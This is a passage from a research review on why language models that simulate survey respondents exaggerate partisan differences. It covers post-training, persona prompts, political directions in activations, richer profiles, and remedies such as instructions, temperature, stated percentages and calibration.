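A *base model* has only learned to predict text, so developers have rewarded it for matching the full mix of answers that people give. Post-training has a different goal. In a common form, the model writes several answers to the same request, human raters score them, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the training also penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, the ideal result is

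new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives 65% to a simulated conservative opposing legal abortion and 35% to supporting it. If raters like both answers equally, nothing changes. If the first answer earns a reward that is higher by 2β, its probability rises to about 93%. Raters who prefer answers that sound typical of a conservative would therefore turn a majority view into a near-certainty. When the reward rises steadily with the log of the old probability, the effect is identical to lowering the temperature.

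This would explain why the model described earlier could state a split correctly but never reproduced it in its own answers. It also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that human feedback makes models follow personas better but with less variety. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that post-training erases variation across cultures.

However, narrowing the mix of answers does not always push parties apart. If 60% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats support a proposal, a model that always gives each group's more common answer will show 100% support in both parties, and the gap disappears. The question about confidence in banks is probably similar, because the most common answer is likely the same in every political group. If so, narrowing alone should have made the simulated groups more alike, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite.

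Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models. In their first experiment, each model wrote the opinion of a person who liked, disliked or felt neutral about some group. The base models expressed the stated attitude almost 80% of the time. The post-trained models did so about 20 percentage points less often, largely because they avoided saying anything negative. But when the person and the group were defined by political party, the two versions expressed the stated attitude almost equally often.

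In the second experiment, Lyman and colleagues gave the models profiles of 1,322 real Americans and asked for four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. The same Americans had done this task themselves. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the words and guess the party of whoever had written them.

Post-training made the models' words more positive and less extreme, which moved them further from the human answers on extremeness. Both people and base models used more negative and extreme words about Republicans than about Democrats, and post-training removed much of this difference. But it also made it easier for GPT-4o to identify the simulated writer's party from the words. For most of the models, this brought GPT-4o's success rate closer to its rate for human writers.

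Post-training made the party label matter more, as the theory predicts, but on this task the base models had mostly given it too little weight. The experiment measured descriptions of the parties, not positions on issues, and the base and post-trained models needed differently worded prompts. It can't show whether post-training causes the wide party gaps and narrow spreads that other researchers have found in survey answers.

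### Facts that look decisive because the prompt lists them

People usually mention a fact because it matters. A persona prompt with six facts followed by a question about taxes therefore implies that those facts should settle the answer, although a real person's answer also depends on many things not in the prompt. Some prompts make this explicit. Choi and colleagues told the models to answer only from the profile and, if it lacked the information, to make a best estimate from the available signals. A model that follows those instructions will give answers that the profile explains very well.

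If this is the cause, adding a fact to the prompt should give that fact too much influence on the answer, and removing it should stop the exaggeration. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia ran this experiment with Chilean voters' positions on a left-right scale. They trained a classifier to predict whether a person was on the left or the right from their demographics and policy choices.

| Choices made by | Left or right identified correctly |
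|---|---|
| Real people | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B, told the person's position | 93% |
| Three models, not told the position | 52–56% |
| Always guessing the larger side | 57% |

Real people's choices were only a rough guide to their politics. Qwen's choices for simulated people revealed their politics almost perfectly when the prompt stated them, but no model's choices revealed them at all when it didn't. Stating the person's politics changed how the simulated person voted but, as reported earlier, did not make the votes more accurate.

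The prompt can also explain invented differences. When a prompt includes a person's education alongside a question about government support, the model may base its answer on education, whether or not education predicts anything. Qi and colleagues' election study fits this explanation, since leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the errors for men and women.

But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because models don't exaggerate every fact they receive. Ideology was the only trait in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' biographies that had much effect on the answers. Choi and colleagues' models ignored whole blocks of information about personal networks, even when those facts came first in the prompt. Listing facts in a prompt may encourage a model to use them, but which ones it uses must depend on what it learned in training.

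### One direction for left and right

While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in these numbers, meaning that changing them in fixed proportions makes the concept stronger or weaker. If a model represented politics mainly as one direction from left to right, the word "conservative" would move the activations along it, and the model's answers on taxes, guns and abortion would all shift together. This would produce the high correlations between issues that Bang and colleagues measured.

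Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found such a direction in three small models from 2023. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, recorded its activations, and fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict each politician's ideal point, or left-right score. For politicians left out of the fitting, the best probes' predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores. More flexible probes did hardly any better, which suggests that the information lies along a straight line.

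Without further training, the probes also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, so they had not simply picked up memorized scores. Kim and colleagues then pushed the activations along the direction while the models wrote short essays on nine issues. Pushing right made the essays more conservative on all nine, most reliably on immigration and abortion. Since the researchers changed only the activations, this shows that the direction affects what the model writes. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used a similar technique to shift models' political positions in several languages.

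Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic tweet, a probe would rank them correctly about 94% of the time. When Tam pushed the model one way along this direction, it described Medicare for All as more equitable and effective, and when pushed the other way, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers.

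Tam's results also show that one direction doesn't fully capture partisanship. Removing it should have made the model neutral, but the model then called Medicare for All a step back for patient care and still leaned left on repealing Obamacare. Pushing the model right on Obamacare produced more opposition to repeal rather than support. Tam also found that the line between the average Republican and average Democratic tweet ranked pairs correctly only about 72% of the time, and takes this as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar view and fits a separate direction for each of several political dimensions.

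Both Kim and colleagues and Tam also used politicians, whose positions do fall close to a single line, so any good representation of Congress would contain a direction matching that line. To show that this direction causes caricature, researchers would need to find that a model also uses it for ordinary voters, without using whatever else it has learned about them.

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that a persona does more than shift the model's position on a fixed liberal-conservative scale. In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, how liberal or conservative a word seemed had almost no relation to how good or bad it seemed (a correlation of 0.02 across 9,493 common words). With a liberal persona, more liberal words also seemed better (a correlation of 0.75), while a conservative persona produced the same pattern for conservative words (0.79). The persona also changed contrasts with no obvious link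 to policy. For example, "hard" was associated with "good" only under the conservative persona.

These changes affected the model's judgments. When the researchers pushed the model along one contrast, its ratings of words on other contrasts also changed. The size of these side effects differed between the personas roughly as the internal changes predicted (a correlation of 0.69). A short label can therefore change many associations at once, including ones that have little to do with the question. But the study compared the personas with each other and with partisan media, not with survey answers, so it can't show that the changes are larger than the real differences between liberals and conservatives.

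### Why larger models are no better

If models exaggerated because they had learned too little about the public, larger and newer ones should exaggerate less, but the comparisons by size described earlier show no sign of that. This counts against any explanation based on limited capacity, including the idea that a model compresses politics into one direction because it can't represent more. Kim and colleagues, like Tam, tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results can't explain why much larger models do no better.

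The training-text explanation fits more easily. A larger model learns the associations in its text more thoroughly, but if those associations are exaggerated, learning them better won't correct them. Kozlowski and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and found that the differences between liberal and conservative personas were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between models.

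The prompt explanation also fits, since more capable models usually follow instructions more closely and so may rely more on the profile. The prediction for post-training is unclear because newer models may go through more of it, but Lyman and colleagues cite research showing that post-training distorts a model's probabilities less in larger models.

The most likely explanation is therefore that models learn from text that ties a label to a full set of opinions, and then receive prompts instructing them to rely on the label. Post-training probably removes some of the remaining variety. This is an inference from separate studies, because none of them measured the party gap while independently varying the training text, post-training and prompt.

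## Does a fuller description of the person help?

If a model exaggerates because it has little more than a label to work from, a fuller description of the person might help. Researchers have tried giving models a position on a left-right scale, a paragraph of self-description, an invented life story, old social media posts, hundreds of survey answers and a two-hour interview. Some of these made simulated people much more accurate, some made almost no difference, and old posts made many simulated people too partisan.

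The results may be mixed because a new fact helps only if it adds information about the missing issue beyond what the label provides. The conservative from earlier, for example, has a 65% chance of wanting abortion to be illegal. If we learn that this person opposes public funding for abortion, the chance might rise to 90%, and if they support it, the chance might fall to 20%. Either way, we can guess more confidently than before.

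Suppose we learn instead that the person watches Fox News, owns a Trump hat and follows Republican politicians online. If these facts only confirm that the person is conservative, the chance should stay at 65%. But a model might treat each one as new evidence. If each fact is twice as common among opponents of legal abortion as among supporters, the model would calculate

odds = (0.65 / 0.35) × 2 × 2 × 2 ≈ 14.9

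which is a probability of 94%. On this account, facts about issues narrow a gap, while facts that only signal identity deepen the stereotype. That would explain why a left-right position made simulated Chileans' politics easier to recover but lowered their agreement with the real voters. Several other results are harder to explain this way.

### Interviews and survey answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of different kinds of information, and the team has since updated it with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 of the survey's questions from five kinds of profile.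 Profiles that included survey answers left out the ones the model had to predict.

| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly | Progress toward the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
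| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column shows how far each profile moves the model's accuracy from that of always giving the most common answer toward the 79.5% that people achieve when they repeat the survey. Researchers more often divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency, which makes weak profiles look better. For the interview-based simulations, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites ratios of 0.83 with the interview and 0.74 with demographic facts alone. By the figures in the table, always giving the most common answer would score 0.75.

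The self-written paragraph covered a person's background, personality and demographics, but was no more useful than the demographic facts. The interview worked much better, apparently because of its content. It stated the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Randomly removing 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy to 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview provided about three-quarters of its advantage over demographic facts.

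Survey answers helped most with questions about attitudes, while the interview helped most with work, background, religion, class and well-being. This fits the explanation, since each source helped most with subjects close to those it covered. Neither improved predictions of how people would share money in economic games, presumably because people's accounts of their lives reveal little about what they do when real money is at stake.

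Richer profiles also reduced caricature, shrinking three distortions by more than half but eliminating none of them. The average correlation between a person's ideology and their other attitudes was 0.57 in simulations with demographic facts, 0.38 in those with the interview and survey answers, and 0.26 among the real participants. The average correlation between answers to pairs of questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 among the participants. The spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human level.

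Park and colleagues also tested whether simulated answers agreed more with the real person's answers or with a demographic stereotype, which was a simulation given only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations given the self-written paragraph agreed more with the stereotype, by 15.6 percentage points, while those given the interview and survey answers agreed more with the real person, by 3.6 points.

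Survey answers made the model's accuracy more even across ideological groups, but the interview alone may not have. With demographic facts alone, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the groups that the model predicted best and worst. Adding survey answers reduced the difference to 4.5 points, and adding both survey answers and the interview reduced it to 5.2. Adding only the interview reduced it to 6.9, which could be chance. People's own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so much of the remaining difference may come from some groups answering less consistently.

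Three members of the research team have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before Simile was founded, but the original registered plan did not include the profiles with survey answers or the measures of distortion.

### Hundreds of answers about something else

A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent built from one real person's data. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a dataset for building twins from more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions each. It reports that the twins predicted people's answers to held-back questions 87% as accurately as people repeated their own answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test, comparing their answers with the same people's across 164 outcomes from 19 new studies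 on subjects from politics to luxury shopping. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Twins given hundreds of extra answers were not detectably more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology.

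The correlation improved more because it measures whether the twins' answers rank people in the right order. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. If their twins both answer 3, each is one point off. If fuller profiles lead the twins to answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but their answers are now in the right order. Fuller profiles would help a researcher who wants to know who is more likely to support a policy, although a correlation of 0.197 is low.

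The content of the 500 questions probably explains much of this disappointing result. They included 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 48 from experiments on biases in judgment, 40 on pricing and 34 on economic preferences, but had no section on policy opinions. To answer a question about immigration, the twin still had to rely mainly on the person's party and ideology. The correlation was lower for political outcomes than for others, which fits this explanation.

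Peng and colleagues also found that the full twins' answers were closer to those of twins with only demographic facts (an average distance of 0.132 of the scale) than to the real people's answers (0.252). They interpret this as stereotyping. Some of this closeness is unavoidable, because both kinds of twin use the same model and the same 14 facts, while people's answers also contain noise. The full twins were no more accurate than the demographic ones, which is better evidence that they made little use of the other answers.

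### Twins that know a person's views on policy

Pew Research Center gave its twins much more political information, so its results test the explanation more strictly. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) says each profile listed the person's ideology, their votes in 2022 and 2024, many demographic facts, and 71 answers from an earlier political survey on subjects such as transgender athletes and cuts to Social Security. A second model added observations about what the answers might imply. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered three surveys in the role of thousands of real panel members.

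Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports an average error of 12 points across nearly 300 questions. The average was 16 points for Republicans and 14 for Democrats, including people who lean toward each party. The table combines some of that study's examples with approval ratings from Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026).

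| Group and opinion | Real people | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans with a favorable view of Israel | 58% | 95% |
| Democrats who think billionaires are bad for the country | 45% | 86% |
| Republicans who approve of Trump, January 2026 | 72% | 88% |
| Republicans who approve of Trump, April 2026 | 69% | 88% |
| Democrats who approve of Trump, April 2026 | 5% | 8% |

The first two rows show caricature despite a detailed profile. They fit the explanation only if the 71 answers had little bearing on either question. That is plausible for the question about Israel but less so for the one about billionaires, because someone's views on Social Security should give some clue to their views on great wealth.

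The error on Trump may instead come from the model relying on old polls. In Pew's polls, approval of him among Republicans was 84% at the start of his second term and then declined. A profile from 2025 can't correct the error, however detailed it is, because it doesn't show who has changed their mind since.

Some errors went against the stereotype. Only 17% of the twins accepted face coverings for immigration officers, while 38% of real adults did, mainly because the model greatly underestimated acceptance among Republicans. The twins also avoided strong positions on abortion. None wanted it illegal in all cases, compared with 11% of real adults.

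The choice of model mattered too. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.6 each simulated the same 6,700 people. Among real adults, 69% were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country, compared with 70% in Opus's simulation and 100% in GPT-5.1's. On a variety of topics, GPT-5.1's simulated public was more extreme than the real one, while Opus's was more moderate. Even a long profile evidently leaves much for the model to fill in. But all of these twins had long profiles, so the errors don't show how much the 71 answers helped.

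Verasight also found that extra political information did not reliably help. The firm sells surveys of real people, so it would benefit if simulated ones failed. In one experiment, Verasight added people's voting records and their views on Trump's tariffs, switched to a newer model, and had it reason step by step. Predictions of people's votes for Congress improved, but predictions of Trump's approval rating got worse, and predictions about immigration remained far off. The worse approval predictions don't fit the explanation, because someone's view of Trump's tariffs should help to predict whether they approve of him. But Verasight made all these changes at once, so one of the other changes could have hidden a benefit from the added information.

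Verasight's later system, which pulled both parties toward an even split, is weaker evidence against fuller profiles. Its simulated people had real demographics from census data, but the firm had to predict their party, ideology, past vote, news habits and view of the economy with separate statistical models. If those predictions were independent, many simulated Republicans would have been liberals or Harris voters, and even a perfect language model would have made the parties look too moderate.

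### Past posts

Some of a person's old posts may state a view on an issue, while others only express support for a side. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) studied 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 U.S. election. The researchers had six models from three families reply to the same posts these people had answered.

One version of the prompt gave only a number for the person's political leaning, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The other gave the person's username, bio and 30 earlier posts, but no number. Nudo and colleagues calculated the number by having a classifier label at least 50 of the person's posts as pro-Democratic (−1), neutral (0) or pro-Republican (1), then averaging the labels. They used the same classifier on the models' replies.

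With the posts, the replies matched the person's side more often. When the larger DeepSeek model simulated Republicans, the share of pro-Republican replies rose from about 45% with the number alone to 95% with the posts. But when it simulated people classified as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The next table covers all replies and is calculated from counts in the study's supplement. Each cell gives the figure for the number alone, then the figure for past posts.

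| Source of replies | Neutral replies | Emoji per 100 replies | Hashtags per 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 48% | 32 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30% → 36% | 15 → 69 | 23 → 7 |
| Gemma 3 | 38% → 18% | 11 → 116 | 39 → 27 |
| Mistral, large | 57% → 13% | 18 → 77 | 23 → 42 |
| Mistral, small | 27% → 7% | 211 → 283 | 75 → 74 |
| DeepSeek, large | 54% → 8% | 30 → 99 | 58 → 59 |
| DeepSeek, small | 44% → 13% | 52 → 110 | 58 → 62 |

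Real people, including partisans, often write replies that support neither side. When given a person's past posts, five of the six models wrote far fewer neutral replies than real people did, and all six used at least twice as many emoji. Nudo and colleagues call this *generative exaggeration*, meaning that the models overdid the most noticeable features of a person's posts. Given these posts, the larger DeepSeek model used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as real users, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #KamalaHarris2024 up to 10 to 15 times as often.

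However, the extra context can't explain most of the overuse of hashtags, because all six models already used at least nine times as many as real people when they had only the number. Adding past posts clearly increased hashtag use in just one model and reduced it in both of Google's. The posts also brought the variety of the models' vocabulary closer to that of real users.

Toxicity rose as well. An automated classifier rated about 5% of the real replies as toxic. The models wrote few toxic replies when they had only the number, but with past posts, Google's models wrote them more often than people did. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply's toxicity against the 30 posts in the prompt. If a model matched the person's usual tone, about half of its replies would rank in the more toxic half. Replies from nearly all the models tended to rank higher than that, and many of Gemma's were at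 least as toxic as every post in the prompt.

Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The counts in the supplement don't clearly support this. When the models were given users' past posts, 42–65% of their replies were pro-Democratic, compared with 20% of the real replies, and 20–29% were pro-Republican, compared with 32%. All six models also exceeded the human rate of hashtag use by more in pro-Democratic replies than in pro-Republican ones. But the supplement groups replies by the side they supported, not by the user being simulated, and the models may have exaggerated other traits, such as toxicity, more for right-leaning users.

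The results with past posts partly fit the explanation. The posts all came from a collection about the election, so the prompt showed only what each person had written about it, and 30 posts supporting Trump mostly repeat the same fact about the person's identity. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a person's full history, including posts about work or football, might produce a less partisan simulation.

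But when given only the number, most of the models often replied neutrally or even took the wrong side, although a bare signal of identity should have produced strong stereotypes. This may be partly because a leaning of "−0.64" is an odd way to describe somebody, even with the ends of the scale explained. Numbered scales also caused trouble in the Chilean study.

### Invented life stories

A life story can add detail without adding any facts about the real person. In 2024, Moon and colleagues introduced *Anthology*, a method that uses such life stories, and tested it on opinion surveys. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version.

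A base model invents a person by answering open-ended interview questions from the same source as Park and colleagues' questions. A second model discards text that contradicts itself or doesn't read like an interview. The researchers then ask each invented person for demographic details, including party, and match each real participant to the most similar invented person. They also cite Kang and colleagues (2025) as showing that longer stories improve accuracy on a test of social attitudes.

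Moon and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which people divide money with a stranger or entrust money to one. Real people are more generous to members of their own party than to those of the other, and the researchers tested whether simulated people showed the same amount of favoritism. They compared life stories with three short formats that listed demographic facts, using three base models and results from four games with real people.

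With life stories, the simulated favoritism was off by an average of 8–15% of the typical human level, depending on the model, compared with 28–43% for the short formats. The comparison is fair because all the formats used the same models and consistency checks.

This success contradicts the explanation, since the stories contained no information about how the real participants would treat either party. The short formats produced too little favoritism in 59 of 72 comparisons, so these models were not exaggerating the party label, and the stories may have helped by strengthening its effect. Lyman and colleagues likewise found that base models mostly gave the label too little weight. Moon and colleagues argue that a base model has learned many people's voices and needs a lot of text to settle on one.

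The effect of identity information may therefore depend on how strongly a model already reacts to the label. A longer portrait can bring a model closer to real people if it reacts too weakly, as base models did in these games, but may push it further from them if it already reacts too strongly. The replies on X also fit this explanation better, because several models showed too little partisanship when given only a number and too much when given past posts.

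GPT-6-sol, an assistant rather than a base model, was no more accurate on the Korean policy questions described earlier when it was given life stories. Life stories can also make answers more random.

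## Can prompts and recalibration correct it?

Fuller profiles require information about the person that researchers often don't have. Without that information, and without changing the model, researchers can still tell it not to stereotype, make its answers more random, ask it for percentages, or adjust its answers to match published polls. Each remedy addresses a different part of the distortion, and some make simulated people look less partisan mainly by making them less consistent.

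### Telling the model not to stereotype

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bang and colleagues told models that "real people often hold mixed views that do not follow a single party line" and instructed them to answer as a specific individual. The table shows results before and after this addition for their first survey, which covered climate, taxes and other policies. Each figure is a multiple of the human level.

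| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 → 1.51 | 1.76 → 1.33 | 2.23 → 1.65 |
| Cross-issue correlation | 1.73 → 1.53 | 2.80 → 2.69 | 4.65 → 4.10 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 → 2.80 | 4.30 → 3.94 | 7.56 → 6.74 |
| Spread within parties | 0.91 → 0.84 | 0.56 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.33 |

The instruction removed 39–57% of the excess gap between the parties, but it also made members of the same party, who were already too similar, more alike. Every simulated Democrat gets the same instruction, so it probably moves them all toward the middle together. It can't identify which of them are unusually conservative on taxes. Because the gap and the spread both shrank, party still explained nearly as much of the variation as before. Four other wordings, including one with the phrase "avoid stereotypes", were at most slightly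 better. The warnings that Jeoung and colleagues tested also had uneven effects across models.

Asking directly for variety has a similar weakness. *Plausible but Not Valid*, which uses a Lithuanian survey about work, reports a test in which six models were told to use the full answer scale and vary their answers as a real person would. The standard deviation of each simulated person's answers rose from 0.82 to 0.99, closer to the 1.19 of real employees, but the score for matching the real correlations between answers fell from 0.68 to 0.66. Showing the models three real employees' complete answers had almost no effect.

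### Raising the temperature

The effect of a higher temperature on a model's answers depends on how concentrated its probabilities already are. At a temperature of 2, a 65–35 split becomes 58–42, but an answer with a probability of 99.9% falls only to 97%.

Many current models seem to be closer to the second case. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a linguistics study, found that a model's answers hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found that samples from GPT, Gemini and Grok had nearly the same averages and spreads at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. *Plausible but Not Valid* found no effect of temperature distinguishable from chance, and notes that several leading models no longer let users change it.

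When a higher temperature does change the answers, it makes each simulated person less consistent without creating lasting differences of opinion between them. Wang and colleagues found that raising the temperature made simulated members of nonpolitical groups more varied, but still not as varied as real people.

Random answers also weaken every correlation, so adding them can make a simulated public more realistic only if its correlations are too strong. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, above its default moved correlations between different questionnaires further from the human ones in all three models.

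### Asking for percentages

A model can often describe a split that it fails to reproduce, so a researcher can ask it what percentage of conservatives would choose each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this method with reading the probabilities of the next token (the next piece of text) and with having the model write a sequence of 30 answers. The first test used a biased coin, and the prompt stated the bias. The next-token probabilities were still far from the stated bias, while the sequences and the percentages the model gave were much closer.

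They then asked models for the views of groups such as Democrats, Republicans and women. The questions came from Pew surveys, international surveys and a new survey about interest in 235 books. They measured error with the *total variation distance*:

distance = ½ × Σ_k |real share choosing option k − model's share for option k|

The distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. If real conservatives split 65–35 and the model's answers split 99–1, the distance is 0.34.

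| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability would produce an error of 0.363, lower than any of the next-token figures. The comparison slightly disadvantages the sequences, because even 30 draws from the real distribution would have an average error of 0.115. Rescaling the next-token probabilities with a temperature cut GPT-4's error to 0.273 but Llama's only to 0.469. Temperature can therefore correct some models' percentages, but it can't create simulated people with lasting differences of opinion.

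These models are old, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most newer general-purpose models are also more accurate when they state percentages than when they answer one person at a time. The main exceptions were models trained specifically on data about human behavior.

Models can still stereotype when asked to state percentages. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities, the overall results came much closer to the real ones, but the stereotyping index stayed positive. Meister and colleagues found that models given only the label "Democrat" greatly overestimated Democrats' interest in reading. On average, the models put 25% of Democrats at "very likely to read this book" and 13% at "very unlikely", compared with 12% and 33% among real Democrats. Including the group's real answers to the five most similar questions in the prompt greatly reduced this error and improved overall accuracy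 for every model except GPT-3.5.

Meister and colleagues also had people guess the percentages for the Pew and book questions. The participants' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Guessing more accurately than people is a low standard, since people are known to misjudge the other party and few pollsters would accept participants' guesses about one another in place of a survey.

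A list of percentages also contains no people. To turn it into a simulated public, a researcher has to draw answers from it, and separate draws for each question produce people whose views are unrelated and change whenever someone asks again. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) examines a possible solution, which is to give the model each drawn answer before asking the next question. In principle this can produce realistic combinations of views, because

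P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

The second equality also provides a check, because asking the questions in reverse order should give the same combinations. Using generated answers this way had mixed effects on how realistic the combinations were. The test covered only selected yes/no questions and one version of a commercial model.

### Matching published results

Pollsters often correct a sample by weighting some respondents more than others, but as with silicon sampling, this corrects only the mix of people. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes panels whose demographics were up to 5.4 points off their targets. Weighting the panels to match those targets changed the average error only from 17.56 to 17.71 points when simulated people gave definite answers, and from 10.64 to 10.60 when they gave probabilities.

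*Calibration* changes the answers themselves. In the worked example from earlier, 98% of simulated liberals and 5% of simulated conservatives say yes to a proposal, compared with 70% and 40% of real ones. The simulated topline is 51.5% and the real one is 55%. To match it, a researcher can change about 7% of the "no" answers to "yes". Liberals stay at 98% and conservatives rise to 12%. The topline now matches, but the gap between the groups is still 86 points instead of 30.

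A researcher who also has the percentages for each group can correct the groups separately, by changing 29% of the liberals' "yes" answers to "no" and 37% of the conservatives' "no" answers to "yes". This is how calibration to party crosstabs works. The gap is then exactly 30 points, but the published percentages don't show which conservatives' answers should change. If the model treats all conservatives alike, calibration only gives each of them a 40% chance of saying "yes" each time.

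Bang and colleagues found that, on the first survey, matching the toplines lowered Qwen's cross-issue correlation from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human level, and matching the party crosstabs lowered it to 1.21. Gemma's fell from 2.80 to 2.43 with toplines and to 2.03 with party crosstabs. Matching the party crosstabs removes the excess gap between the parties by construction, but the simulated people within a party can still have views that are too closely correlated.

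Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether calibrated models produce realistic individuals. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one. They then took the distance that 95% of real people fall within and divided it by the same measure calculated between two sets of real people. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the public as well as another human sample would.

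| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Six language models, calibrated | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models, not calibrated | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The calibrated models did slightly better than drawing each answer separately, so they must capture something about which opinions go together. But the copula, which uses only the real percentages and correlations, did better still. Varying the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed a model's score by at most 0.033, and higher temperatures produced more simulated people who resembled no real respondent.

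The calibration in this test had the advantage of using real answers from the same groups the models were simulating. Calibration always needs real answers to the question, so it can't help with a question nobody has polled. It is more useful when a researcher has the published percentages and wants to know something they don't show, such as which views tend to be held by the same people.

### Less partisan, or only less consistent?

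Bang and colleagues also measured test-retest reliability to find out whether the remedies made simulated people more realistic or only more random. The next table shows Qwen's results on the first survey after calibration to party crosstabs. Correlation error measures how far the full set of correlations is from the real set, and the other two columns give multiples of the human level.

| Method | Correlation error | Test-retest reliability | Cross-issue correlation |
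|---|---|---|---|
| Human floor | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Demographic and political profile only | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Best of five instructions | 1.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| First-person backstory | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Life story written from the profile | 1.46 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| Anthology (matched life story) | 1.87 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

With the best instruction, the simulated people's reliability was only 42% of the human level, although the instruction looks like a complete success in the last column. Across all the usual remedies, reliability was 33–59% of the human level. Simulated people switched sides in 14.9–18.1% of repeat answers, about twice the 8.1% rate for real people who answered again ten days later.

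Answers were inconsistent even without the remedies, since the plain profile had a reliability of only 52%. Instructions, higher temperature and most of the backstories lowered reliability further. Anthology raised it slightly, though Bang and colleagues had to run it on assistants rather than the base models it was designed for.

Most of the variety that the remedies seemed to add was random. Bang and colleagues then removed this randomness by making each simulated person answer more consistently. Qwen's correlation errors rose to 2.24–2.54, well above the plain profile's 1.65, because nearly all members of each party now gave the party's most common answers.

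Gemma's reliability stayed at 85–98% of the human level under every remedy except Anthology, but its cross-issue correlation also stayed at about 1.7 to 2 times the human level. The usual remedies mostly failed to weaken the links between Gemma's answers on different issues. They did weaken those links for Qwen, but they also made its answers less consistent.

### Giving each simulated person lasting differences

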